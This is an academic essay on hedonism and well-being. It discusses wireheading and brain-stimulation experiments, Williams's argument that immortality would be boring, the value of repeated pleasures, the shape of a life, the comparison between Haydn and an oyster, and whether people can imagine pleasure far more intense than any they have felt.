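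Explanations of this kind can also undermine the belief that pleasure is good, since that belief has causes too. A hedonist could answer that we know pleasure is good from how it feels, not from the desires it has produced in us. That answer doesn't presuppose hedonism, because most rival theories also count pleasure as good, at least when people want it. But it leaves open whether anything else is good. Crisp also favours pleasure because all human beings have sought it, whereas cultures differ in how they value individual accomplishment. He suggests that people may have begun to value accomplishment because hunter-gatherers rewarded successful members of the group. Here Crisp infers what is good from what people seek, an inference that hedonists reject when Nozick's followers make it.

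Crisp also describes R, who writes a great novel, makes scientific advances and has all of P's virtues, but feels no enjoyment or suffering. Perhaps she acts from duty. Crisp doubts that R's life is of any value *for her*, which suggests that achievement and virtue do a person no good without pleasure. But R is at least as hard to imagine as Q, and readers may be picturing someone severely depressed. Even if Crisp is right about R, achievement might still benefit people, but only when they enjoy it. Crisp asks why something that adds value alongside enjoyment should add none without it, but a theory could hold that real achievement and enjoyment are good in combination. Such a theory fits both most people's view that P is better off than Q and Crisp's view that R's achievements do her no good.

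## Lives of constant pleasure with nothing else in them

A wireheaded person has constant strong pleasure and nothing else, which makes her the opposite of Crisp's R, who achieves a great deal but enjoys none of it. A user of Nozick's experience machine seems to herself to be writing a novel or making a friend, but a wireheaded person has no such experiences. She therefore has no false beliefs about them, so objections to the machine that depend on deception can't explain what, if anything, is wrong with her life.

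In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would want to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would need nothing more. Socrates then supposes that this life lacks mind, memory, knowledge and true opinions. Protarchus wouldn't know whether he was enjoying himself, couldn't remember having done so, and couldn't expect any pleasure to come. Socrates says this would be the life of an oyster rather than a man, and Protarchus has no answer. They also reject a life of thought without any pleasure, and settle on a mixture of the two.

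A hedonist can accept much of this. Remembering a good holiday and looking forward to the next one are both pleasant, so someone who can do neither usually has less pleasure. But the example requires the oyster to enjoy the greatest pleasures, and if it has less pleasure for this reason, it doesn't. If its present pleasure is great enough to make up for the loss, hedonism implies that it is no worse off. Someone can also enjoy something without knowing that she is enjoying it, as a baby presumably enjoys milk. If pleasure does require some awareness that an oyster lacks, then an oyster feels no pleasure, and its life is not an example of a very pleasant one. Many readers doubt that oysters feel anything, which probably explains much of why the comparison is persuasive.

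A wireheaded woman could keep her memory and intelligence but be too absorbed in pleasure to use them. Her life is a fairer test of hedonism than the oyster's.

### The universal pure pleasure machine

Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that even a majority in favour of the experience machine wouldn't show that most people are open to hedonism, because Nozick's machine and its variants offer a rich life that may include the pursuit of truth, beauty or philosophy. This seems right, since a mathematician in the tank could really prove a theorem, and someone who chose the machine for that reason would not be a hedonist.

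Inglis imagined a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives its user a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual world. She asked participants whether this was "a good future that we should desire to achieve", and only 5.3 per cent said yes. Buscicchi notes that this was the first study in the experience machine literature to take place at a Chinese university.

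The question is a poor test of hedonism about well-being, because it asks about the future of the whole world. Connecting everyone is meant to remove the worry about abandoning other people, but Buscicchi suggests that it may instead prompt moral judgements, since people tend to think that moral rules apply to everyone, while they accept that what is good for one person may not be good for another. Also, if everyone is connected, nobody composes music, raises children or finds out how the universe began. Someone could think this a terrible end to history and still believe that each person in the machines is doing extremely well. The wording also combines two questions, whether the future is good and whether we should aim for it, so a participant who thought it good but didn't think we should aim for it would have to answer no. Inglis concludes that hedonism is a deficient "theory of value",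 and her result bears more directly on that broad claim than on a claim about what is good for the person in the machine.

The comparison with heroin may also distort people's answers, because they associate heroin with needles, theft and early death even if the story excludes any harm. Just over half of Hindriks and Douven's participants accepted their pleasure pill, but the pill left the rest of life intact and the question was about the participant alone. The two results therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from the word "heroin". A survey could test this by describing the same state to one group as a heroin high and to another as the joy of hearing wonderful news.

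Where a study is done may also matter, though perhaps less than one would expect. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked people in two large studies, with 2,392 and 6,239 participants, to choose their ideal level of pleasure, health, intelligence and several other things. Members of "holistic" cultures, a label psychologists commonly apply to China and its neighbours, chose lower levels of all of them for themselves, but their ideals for society, which are closer to what Inglis asked about, didn't differ from other people's. The finding about personal ideals still suggests another way to misread a refusal of endless pleasure. Someone who would also turn down perfect health or a vastly longer life may simply dislike extremes, in which case her refusal tells us little about pleasure in particular.

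Even a result as lopsided as 5.3 per cent can't be strong evidence if the question is biased. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of people would have rejected this future even if hedonism were true, because of the moral reaction and the mention of heroin. Even a unanimous rejection would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, in favour of the view that something besides pleasure matters. A rejection rate of 94.7 per cent gives a ratio of about 1.18, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.54.

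### What electrical stimulation of the brain does

Nobody has lived a wireheaded life, but experiments on animals and a small number of patients have shaped most people's idea of one. In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where they had passed a current through an electrode in its brain. They let rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a lever. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the front of the brain, pressed it hundreds of times an hour. Olds later recorded thousands of presses an hour with electrodes in other places. He called the regions involved "pleasure centres".

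*Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay on lifelong bliss, describes the popular image that grew out of this work, of an enraptured rat pressing its lever until it dies of starvation and neglect. The image has some basis in a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, who gave rats an hour a day to press for food or stimulation. Some chose so much stimulation that they began to starve. But a year earlier, Valenstein and Beer had found that rats with both available all day generally kept eating and sleeping. The equipment also partly explains the frantic pace. In Olds and Milner's first experiments, the current generally lasted as long as the rat held the lever down. In later experiments, each press typically delivered only a short burst, so a rat that wanted more had to press again, which a person with a continuous current would not need to do.

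The human evidence is much thinner, and comes largely from people who were in no position to refuse. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into patients' brains in 1950. Many had schizophrenia or other severe psychiatric illnesses, and it is doubtful whether they could give informed consent by today's standards. In 1963 he described two men who could stimulate their own brains by pressing buttons. One had narcolepsy, and said that stimulating the septal area felt like building up to an orgasm that never arrived. The other had epilepsy and also found septal stimulation pleasant, but the button he pressed most often stimulated a different region, the thalamus. It made him feel that he was about to recover a memory he couldn't quite grasp, which frustrated him.

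Heath's best-known patient, B-19, was a depressed young man with epilepsy and a history of drug use. In the early 1970s Heath used the stimulation to try to change B-19's homosexuality, which psychiatrists no longer regard as an illness. B-19 pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took it away. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal. These are one doctor's accounts of patients who depended on him, so we can't learn from them how pleasant the stimulation was.

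The pressing itself doesn't settle the question either, as the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown. He distinguishes *wanting*, the motivation to obtain a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. The two normally go together, but they depend on partly different systems in the brain. Berridge measures liking in rats by their faces, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will starve beside a pile of food, yet they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. Conversely, when Berridge and Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus of rats in 1991, the rats ate greedily but showed no more signs of liking the food than before, and if anything more signs of disliking it.

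Olds's rats and Heath's patients may have resembled addicts more than people in bliss, if the stimulation they worked for mainly produced wanting. Berridge has suggested this about B-19, whose case notes describe many urges but little that sounds like ecstasy. The suggestion is plausible, especially given the man who kept pressing the frustrating button, but it is hard to prove because facial reactions to sugar measure only one kind of pleasure, and B-19 did report some pleasure.

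Other patients seem to have felt real happiness. In 2012 Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins described a man who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, another part of the reward system, to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. As his doctors raised the voltage he became happier, until he said that the feeling was almost too much and preferred a lower setting. Later he asked whether they could make him a little happier for the coming weeks, and they declined. Unlike the rat at the lever, he could describe how he felt, compare one setting with another and ask for less.

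An addict who presses a button all day without enjoying it gains nothing that a hedonist values, so judging that she is badly off does not contradict hedonism. Her case is a problem for desire theories. Derek Parfit imagined taking a drug that gives him no pleasure but makes him wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose, which he can always satisfy. A theory that simply adds up fulfilled desires implies that the drug makes his life better, which seems absurd.

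A strong desire for more stimulation may not make the stimulation a pleasure. *Hedonism Reconsidered* distinguishes theories on which pleasures share a special feeling from theories on which a pleasure is any experience towards which we have an attitude such as desire. Even on the second kind of theory, the desire has to be for the experience the person is having now, and someone who craves the next burst of current may not care for the present one.

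### Disgust and pity

Suppose a woman feels real, constant pleasure, and she neither craves it nor presses a lever to get it. Many people will still recoil from her life. *Wirehead Hedonism* remarks that the self-stimulating rat strikes us as even more degrading than soma, the pleasure drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. But to call a life degrading is to say that it lacks dignity, which is a different complaint from saying that it is bad for the person who lives it. For example, someone can lose their dignity at a party and still enjoy the evening very much.

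Disgust probably also comes from details that readers add themselves, such as feeding tubes, a slack jaw or an unwashed body. Buscicchi mentions disgust and boredom as reactions that could distort answers about Inglis's machine. Someone who is bored is not feeling constant pleasure, so a reader who imagines boredom has changed the case. We could check the role of disgust by describing two people with exactly the same feelings, one lying in a dim ward and the other sitting upright in a garden with a calm smile. If readers thought the person in the garden was much better off, something other than that person's well-being would be affecting their answers.

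Pity is harder to discount, because it is more closely tied to how someone's life is going. In Thomas Nagel's example, a brain injury leaves an intelligent man with the mind of a contented infant. He has everything he now wants, yet most people think something terrible has happened to him. They don't pity an equally contented real infant. They pity the man for the loss of the life he had, or could have had. Someone who imagines giving up her own life to become a wirehead will naturally feel the same way about herself.

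We can remove this loss by imagining a woman with a normal brain whom a device has kept in bliss since birth. She has never had a marriage or a career to give up, so she doesn't miss them. There may still be some reason to pity her, because she could have had them. But a reader who imagines lying there and longing to get up has misunderstood the case, because the woman has no such longing.

This woman's life still seems, on reflection, to lack something. She has never made a decision, learned why anything happens or cared about another person. The judgement doesn't appear to depend on tubes or heroin, and it is probably the most that a critic of hedonism can draw from wireheading cases. Nobody has surveyed this version, so we don't know how many people share the judgement.

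### Which theories can explain what is missing

We can most easily see what the judgement supports by comparing the blissful woman with a lifelong user of Nozick's machine who feels exactly as much pleasure. Neither has real friends, but the user has experiences of friendship, of solving a puzzle and of looking at a landscape. If the user's life is better, hedonism is false, and contact with the outside world can't explain the difference, because the user has hardly more of it than the blissful woman.

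A mental state theory can explain the difference if it counts more than pleasure. In *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, van der Deijl (2019) proposes such a theory, on which novelty, compassion and aesthetic value in experience also contribute to well-being. He offers it as an answer to the old complaint that hedonism is a "philosophy of swine". Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, counts that complaint among the three objections he blames for hedonism's present unpopularity. Van der Deijl's theory keeps the idea that only what affects a person's experience can affect her well-being, which Bramble considers the right reason to be a hedonist. So someone can reject wireheading without giving up that idea.

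Objective-list theories can also explain the comparison, because some of what happens in the machine is real. The user really understands the proof she works through, and she may make real decisions, even if they change nothing outside the tank. Her friendships are only apparent, so a list theory that valued only friendship would rate her no higher than the woman in bliss. The comparison doesn't show whether her understanding is good in itself or only the experience of it is. To determine that, we would need the earlier comparisons between real and simulated lives that feel the same.

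Desire theories do less well. Heathwood prefers to judge a life by the desires a person has while living it, and by that standard the woman's life is excellent if she wants her pleasure and nothing else. A desire theorist can't appeal to desires she had before the stimulation began, because it began at birth. The theorist could appeal to what she would want if she knew about other lives, but Heathwood's doubt about idealised desires applies here too, since she might learn about friendship and still want only her bliss.

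Hedonists have tried to accommodate the judgement by distinguishing between kinds of pleasure. In the *Republic*, as Crisp (2017) explains, Socrates calculates that a philosopher king's life is 729 times as pleasant as a tyrant's, and John Stuart Mill later defended hedonism by claiming that intellectual pleasures are more valuable than bodily ones. A follower of Mill can say that the wirehead has only the lower kind. But if intellectual pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, their advantage disappears once we stipulate that the wirehead's stimulation is just as pleasant. If they are better because they involve understanding or beauty, something besides pleasure makes them more valuable, and it is doubtful whether the theory is still hedonism.

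The hedonist's best reply is probably to deny the judgement or to explain it by habit. In our experience, people who never decide anything or see anyone are usually unhappy, and we may be unable to set that association aside. Silverstein gives the same kind of explanation for the value people place on reality. The comparison with the machine user also raises the freebie problem, because her life contains everything the other woman's does and more, so people might prefer it just to be safe. The judgement is evidence against hedonism only if people think the machine user is actually better off, and even then it is only modest evidence as long as habit could explain it.

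The judgement also doesn't settle whether the blissful woman is better or worse off than an ordinary person. Most objective lists include pleasure, and unless a list theory limits how much pleasure can contribute, enough of it could outweigh everything she lacks. So even if pleasure is not the only good, the woman may be no worse off than we are.

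## Boredom, variety and the shape of a life as objections to endless bliss

If enough pleasure can outweigh everything else a life lacks, then a life of intense joy that never ends should eventually be better for the person living it than any life anyone has lived so far. Critics object that such a life would become tedious, that its pleasures would stop making it better once they began to repeat, or that constant joy lacks the shape a good life needs. Each objection rests on a different claim, though people often call the life "boring" without separating them.

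### Williams on running out of things to want

In a play by Karel Čapek, Elina Makropulos takes an elixir that keeps her aged 37 for three hundred years. By then nothing interests her, and she lets herself die rather than drink it again. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that anyone who lived long enough would lose interest in life as she did, whatever their temperament.

Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. *Conditional* desires, such as the desire for water, are ones a person has only on the condition that she is alive. *Categorical* desires give her a reason to be alive at all. She may want to finish a novel, for example, or see her children grow up. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct his argument in detail. In outline, it runs as follows:

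1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she now has.
2. After that, she will either be intolerably bored or have acquired quite different categorical desires.
3. If she is intolerably bored, she will have no reason to go on living.
4. If she has quite different desires, she will be someone else, or so unlike her present self that she has no reason now to want that future.
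5. Therefore she has no reason now to want to live for ever.

Several philosophers reject step 1 because some projects have no end. Someone who wants to read every novel will never finish, since authors keep writing new ones, and Neil Levy says the same of the pursuit of truth and justice. Shelly Kagan replies that a project can lose its appeal without being complete. After seeing billions of great paintings, you would still have some left to see, but they might not be new in a way that engaged you. Pereira and Timmerman doubt that there is a plausible principle for how quickly this appeal fades. They mention friendship as a likely exception, because it seems absurd that after a certain number of close friends, another would add nothing.

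John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures are repeatable, like hearing a favourite song, while others are self-exhausting, like reaching the top of Everest, which most climbers want to do only once or a few times. A song played in a loop soon becomes unbearable, but according to the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer thinks this shows only that repeatable pleasures need suitable spacing, and that with enough time between repetitions they could go on for ever.

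Spacing works over an ordinary lifetime. Nobody knows whether it would still work after the millionth repetition, since the longest human life on record lasted 122 years, and some meditators report losing interest even in bliss that they can still produce. But this uncertainty isn't enough to support Williams's claim that boredom is inevitable. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) add in *Immortality and Boredom* that the answer depends on which kinds of boredom and immortality we mean. Elina, for instance, could stop taking the elixir, which makes her immortality easier to accept than one with no way out. The philosopher A. G. Gorman thinks that even the best version of Williams's argument supports only the weaker conclusion that, although a few people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living for ever, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

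To support step 4, Pereira and Timmerman borrow a case from Jeff McMahan. You are twenty and have an illness that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more happy years, but you would come to hate the sports you now like, love the music you now despise and lose touch with your closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. An immortal would change more gradually, though, and Sophie-Grace Chappell points out that an immortal's projects could overlap like the threads in a rope. Marya Schechtman answers that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. David Benatar's objection seems to me the strongest. A small child has almost none of the desires she will have at forty, so step 4 implies that she has no reason to grow up.

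Even if step 4 is true, we can't infer from it how well the later life would go. The person living it could be delighted with her new projects and friends. As with Heathwood's Brand-New Life, someone might decline this life without thinking it bad for the person who ends up living it.

### Whether bliss can merit boredom

The endlessly blissful life never falls below intense joy, so a reader who imagines being bored in it is imagining a different life, as with the wireheaded life. Anyone who objects to endless bliss on grounds of boredom therefore has to argue that the life *merits* boredom, even though the person living it never feels bored.

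Williams anticipated the suggestion that an immortal man could be spared boredom. He thought that people can fail to be bored because they don't notice or reflect enough, and that we could keep an immortal man content by removing whatever awareness would remind him of other possibilities. For Williams, boredom is almost a form of perception, by which a person detects that his relation to his surroundings is poor. Removing his boredom would leave that relation poor and stop him from noticing it.

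Nick Bostrom draws a similar distinction in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would do after technology had solved their practical problems. Advanced enough technology could abolish the feeling of boredom, but people could still ask whether their lives were really interesting. He observes that, on some measures, human lives become less interesting very early. A baby discovers that there is a world, that objects persist when out of sight, and that other people exist, and hardly anything an adult learns in a year compares with this. If a steep fall in novelty made a life not worth continuing, few lives would be worth continuing past infancy.

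It isn't obvious that being interesting makes a life better for the person living it. A defender of endless bliss can agree that the life merits boredom but say that this counts against its meaning, as a defender of Rawls's grass counter can. Thaddeus Metz gives some reason to distinguish boredom from lack of meaning, too. If Mother Teresa had been bored throughout her work with the poor, her life would still have had meaning because of the people she helped.

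Christopher Belshaw describes how a life could go on feeling interesting without novelty. He would be bored by a twentieth performance of *Hamlet* only if he remembered the first nineteen. An immortal with an ordinary memory would eventually forget the novels she had read, so she could reread the same ones for ever and enjoy them each time. Roy Perrett finds this life "nauseating", because any goal she reaches is one she has already reached, and forgotten, infinitely many times, but the immortal herself feels no such nausea.

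In a comparable case from ordinary life, a man with severe memory loss enjoys hearing the same story from his daughter every afternoon, always as if for the first time. We may pity him for what he has lost, but hardly anyone would say that today's enjoyment is worthless to him because he enjoyed the same story yesterday. People have seen lives like his up close, so I would give this judgment more weight than Perrett's reaction to eternity.

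A reader can also mistake her boredom with a description for boredom in the life described. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, reports asking several hundred people to rate descriptions of ideal societies. No description averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. He suggests that such societies sound dull because they lack conflict, and that they also sound uniform and alien. When he read a summary of B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, nearly every sentence seemed to describe an improvement on present life, yet he pictured fake smiles and people half-heartedly playing tennis. The summary he quotes mentions tennis but not half-heartedness. A story about endless joy has even less conflict to hold readers' attention, and they may likewise imagine a half-heartedness that the story doesn't mention.

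### Pleasures that repeat

The objection from variety applies even to someone who is never bored. Bramble, though a hedonist, holds that *purely repeated* pleasures, which feel no different from ones the person has already had, add nothing in themselves to her lifetime well-being. He applies this to Porky, Fred Feldman's imaginary man who spends many years enjoying sexual activities in a pigsty, with no friends and no interesting knowledge. Porky's life doesn't seem high in well-being however long it lasts. According to Bramble, this is partly because bodily pleasures soon become repetitive, whereas each friendship, film and piece of understanding brings a different pleasure. Heathwood objected that Porky could visit new farms, move on to other animals and try drugs. Bramble replies that these would mostly be new ways of producing the same pleasures.

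Hedonists more commonly say that a pleasure's value depends only on its intensity and duration. Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, defends this as an account of happiness, but argues that it needs amending to be equally plausible as an account of well-being. A brain of fixed size can presumably have only a finite number of distinguishable experiences, and so only a finite number of new pleasures. Under Bramble's amendment, once it had felt them all, another million years of joy would add nothing. But the number may be enormous, and a mind that kept growing might never reach a limit. Bramble's claim therefore counts strongly against an eternity of one unchanging joy and much less against an eternity of varied ones.

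One objection to the claim is that people are glad to repeat many pleasures. Bramble discusses a woman who enjoys her coffee every morning, and his own delight in the scent of a gardenia he has smelled a hundred times before. He replies that such pleasures often contain something subtly new, and that even exact repetitions can be useful because they refresh us and keep us going until the next new pleasure. These replies cover most ordinary cases, but not that of a dying woman who smells a gardenia an hour before her death and enjoys it exactly as she always has. Her enjoyment can't help her reach a later pleasure, so Bramble has to say that it added nothing to how well her life went, even though most of us would still bring her the flower.

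*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) raises a dilemma about pain for Bramble's view that repeated pleasures add nothing to well-being. If repeated pains don't count either, then for someone who has already felt every kind of pleasure and pain they are capable of, an eternity of pleasure would make life no better and an eternity of suffering would make it no worse. If repeated pains do count, Bramble has to explain why pleasures are different. His view also has strange implications for how to maximise well-being. Leaving aside any further effects, a person who no longer finds anything new in her favourite music would gain more from one mildly pleasant taste of an unfamiliar fruit than from a thousand evenings of the music.

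It is more plausible that repeated pleasures count for less than new ones but still count for something. Whether an endless life can then become better without limit depends on how quickly their value falls. If each repetition is worth half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the value of the first:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

If the second gardenia is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much and the fourth a quarter, the total value has no upper limit, although after a million repetitions it is only about 14 times the value of the first. Intuitively, the hundredth gardenia matters less than the first. But we can hardly tell by intuition whether the value declines at this rate or fast enough to keep the total finite, and in an endless life the difference between the two totals is infinite.

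### Lives that rise and fall

The claim that someone can feel pleasure without improving her life as a whole is easier to accept if a life's value isn't simply the sum of its moments. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues for this by comparing two lives. One begins with deprivation and a troubled youth and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in disaster and misery. Every moment in one life matches a moment of equal well-being in the other, so the totals are the same, but Velleman thinks most people will judge the rising life better. He adds that if only totals mattered, someone with a happy childhood would already have so much well-being "in the bank" that no later disaster could make her life as bad as it might otherwise have been, but we don't read the early chapters of a biography that way.

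Velleman thinks an event's value depends on how it fits into the story of a life, so later years don't matter more just because they are later. Winning an election after years of work makes sense of a politician's struggles, while winning the lottery would make them superfluous, even if it pleased him just as much. Ten bad years of marriage can likewise become the foundation of a happy one, or be wasted if the couple divorces. On this view, endless bliss lacks something because it contains no misfortune for later events to redeem.

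Other philosophers explain the verdict on the two lives differently. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* uses Benjamin Button, a character who ages backwards, to make the comparison exact. One Button lives forwards and has 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 units of well-being in successive stages. The other lives through the same stages in reverse, so both have a total of 52. At any moment in the rising life, better things lie ahead than behind. Wanting this is reasonable, but it isn't the same as preferring a rising life as such. Someone halfway through a decline would be just as pleased to hear that things were about to improve, even though her life would then be shaped like a V.

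Expectation and memory could also make the totals unequal. Feldman argues that if a person notices the direction of her life and is pleased or upset by it, her pleasures and pains have changed, and if she never notices, it is hard to see how the direction affected her well-being. Velleman considers the similar charge that readers secretly reject the stipulation of equal totals. He doubts it, because people asked for their reason would probably say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. Such answers are weak evidence, because participants in the experience machine surveys also gave reasons for their choices, and Weijers warned that people's choices can have causes they don't know about.

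Velleman's own examples suggest that achievement explains much of why one life seems better than the other. If achievement is itself good for people, the election victory could have been worth more than the lottery win at the time it happened. The two lives would then have different totals, and we wouldn't need to give any value to their shape. Velleman rejects a related explanation based on fulfilled desires. He supposes that throughout the bad years of a marriage you wanted equally strongly to make it work and to start again with someone else, so either ending fulfils one desire and frustrates the other. He still prefers the ending in which your efforts succeed. This is a good reason to doubt that fulfilled desires explain the verdict, but achievement can still explain it.

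A rising life also makes a more satisfying story. Velleman says he means the story of a better life, not a story that is better to tell or hear, but readers may confuse the two. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* imagines a storyteller who has forgotten which Button he is describing. If we hear that Button mostly succeeded and had fulfilling relationships, we can say with some confidence that he had a good life, even without knowing the order of events. This shows that how good a life is doesn't depend only on the order of events, which Velleman could accept.

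Cahn and Vitrano, in *The Trajectory of a Life*, dispute the claim that an improving life is better than a declining one with the same total happiness. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, finds the claim plausible and asks what would best explain it. Both of the lives Velleman compares are familiar, so strangeness can't be the cause of this disagreement.

Even if shape matters, it probably doesn't matter enough to condemn endless bliss. Joshua Glasgow thinks that gains are good in themselves and losses bad in themselves, but he suggests that a life's shape always counts for less than the difference in well-being between its first and last moments. The forwards Button's stages run from 2 to 20, so on this view the rise is worth less than 18 units and his whole life is worth less than 70. A life with 20 units in each of its five stages is worth 100.

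*It's Not the Slope that Matters* also describes a case in which you are happy now, after five years of suffering, and a genie offers to change the past so that those years were happy too. It would be strange to refuse because your life would no longer slope upwards. If you accepted the same offer for every bad year, you would end up with a life of constant happiness. A life that never falls below intense joy could also keep improving, so constant joy doesn't have to be flat.

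### Haydn and the oyster

Velleman's two lives last equally long. Crisp, in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), tests whether length can make up for a lack of quality. He asks readers to imagine being a soul waiting to be born, whom an angel offers the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will have success, friends and a great deal of enjoyment, and will die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating drunk in a warm bath, but the angel will make its life as long as the soul likes.

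Suppose Haydn has 100 units of pleasure a year, or 7,700 in all, and the oyster has 0.01 units a year. If value is simply the sum of pleasure, the oyster's life becomes better than Haydn's after 770,000 years. Most people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster's lasted. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who compared an oyster-like life with a much richer one in 1927, accepted that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough.

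People who choose Haydn may be right that some goods are superior to any quantity of others. Richard Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, defends two orders of value, one incommensurably superior to the other. He thinks that goods don't lose value over time, and that Plato was right that we should want to possess the good for ever. Bramble can also prefer Haydn, because he thinks the oyster's pleasure stops adding anything almost as soon as it begins. Both explain the preference by the value of the two lives, but people might also prefer Haydn because they can't grasp how long 770,000 years is.

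### How people judge duration

Experiments on real episodes suggest that people give duration little weight when they look back. In 1993 Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman showed people pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths, and found that length had little effect on how good or bad the clips seemed afterwards. Kahneman called this *duration neglect*. In another experiment, he and his colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water twice, once for 60 seconds and once for 60 seconds at the same temperature plus 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree. The longer trial involved all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 22 of the 32 chose to repeat it. People seem to judge an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end. These participants had just been through both trials, so having had an experience doesn't prevent the error.

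Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, looked for the same pattern in judgements of whole lives. Participants read about Jen, an unmarried woman who was extremely happy until she died instantly in a car accident. She died at 30 in some versions and at 60 in others, and some versions added five years that were pleasant but less so than the rest. Participants rated how desirable Jen's life was as a whole and how much total happiness it contained. Doubling its length made no difference to either rating, and adding the mildly pleasant years lowered both. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the actor who died young at the height of his fame. The effect remained when the same person rated Jen's life with and without the extra years, and when the raters were older adults. In a reversed version, adding mildly unpleasant years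 to a terrible life made it seem better.

A follower of Velleman could defend the ratings of desirability, since a disappointing final chapter may spoil a story. That defence doesn't work for the ratings of total happiness, because adding five pleasant years can't reduce a total. Participants probably pictured a typical period of Jen's life and rated that. The same habit may affect verdicts on Velleman's two lives, since the falling life ends in misery and the rising one in peace.

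Someone who judges a life by a typical period will choose Haydn's life over the oyster's, however long the oyster lives, because she is comparing 100 units with 0.01. She will also sincerely report that the number of years makes no difference. We should expect the same report if Haydn's goods really were incommensurably superior. The choice of Haydn therefore has a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1 and gives little support to Kraut's two orders of value or to Bramble's claim about repetition.

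The ratio may still be somewhat above 1. People care about duration when they decide about their own lives, and a patient offered either ten or twenty more good years rarely has trouble choosing. Someone who prefers Haydn's life to the oyster's can also say that she understands the number 770,000 and that her judgement doesn't depend on picturing it. We could test whether a failure to grasp duration explains the preference by asking people about a series of smaller trades, each offering a much longer life for slightly less enjoyment, as in Heathwood's reply to Parfit. If they accepted every early trade and refused only once the lives were thousands of years long, such a failure would be a likely explanation. If they refused at the point where Haydn lost his music or his friends, that would be better evidence that those goods matter in a way mild pleasure doesn't.

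Even if we can trust the intuition that Haydn's life is better than the oyster's, it does not count directly against endless bliss. The oyster has a very long life with hardly any pleasure at any moment, and people who turn it down value intensity over length. A life of endless intense joy has both, so someone who prefers Haydn's life to the oyster's for this reason might well prefer the blissful life to Haydn's, provided she could imagine how intense the joy was.

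## Whether we can imagine pleasure far more intense than any we have felt

Suppose someone describes a life in which every moment is a thousand times as pleasant as the best moment you remember. You can understand the description and still have very little idea of the life. The following argument implies that your verdict on it would be worth little, whether you found the life wonderful or unappealing:

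1. To judge how good such a life would be, you have to represent the pleasure in it.
2. You can do this only by drawing on feelings you remember.
3. Remembered feelings are fainter than the originals, and none of them goes beyond the strongest pleasure you have felt.
4. So the life you picture is much less pleasant than the one described.
5. Therefore your verdict is mostly about a different and milder life.

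In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) defends something like step 2. He thinks people in an ordinary state of mind try to imagine extreme bliss by intensifying the elements of their present experience, which seem unable to get much more than about 50 per cent better. He says that describing extreme bliss to someone who can't feel pleasure is like describing colours to someone born without colour vision.

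That comparison exaggerates the problem for most people, who have felt pleasure and lack only its higher degrees. David Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade. She would have the shades on either side to guide her. For a pleasure beyond our past peaks, we have only weaker pleasures to guide us, but we can probably still imagine one slightly stronger than any we have felt. The limit in step 3 is therefore gradual, and our picture presumably gets worse the further we go past it.

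The claim that remembered feelings are faint is plausible. The psychologists Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore argued in 2002 that people can't store an emotional experience and retrieve it, so they reconstruct how they felt from details of the event and general beliefs. A woman who once had a kidney stone can report that it was the worst pain of her life without wincing. But she remembers that it was terrible and what she would have given to stop it, which may be enough for a sensible judgement. Memory can also err in either direction. Unpleasant feelings tend to fade faster than pleasant ones, and people may exaggerate a past joy to make a better story.

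### Paying for birds

Step 4 gets some support from *scope insensitivity*, the tendency to value a problem or a benefit without much regard to its size. The best-known example is a 1992 survey by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, reprinted in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (2010). They asked shoppers in Atlanta how much they would pay to stop birds dying in oil ponds. One group read that the money would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group. In *Scope Insensitivity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that people picture one exhausted bird covered in oil, however many birds the question mentions.

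Similarly, a reader who hears of pleasure ten times or a thousand times as intense as her own may picture the same ecstatic face. But Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, notes that the survey also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so shoppers may have heard three small amounts. Carson lists more than thirty studies in which separate groups paid more for a larger benefit, and he blames most failures to find this difference on small samples, poor design and hurried interviews.

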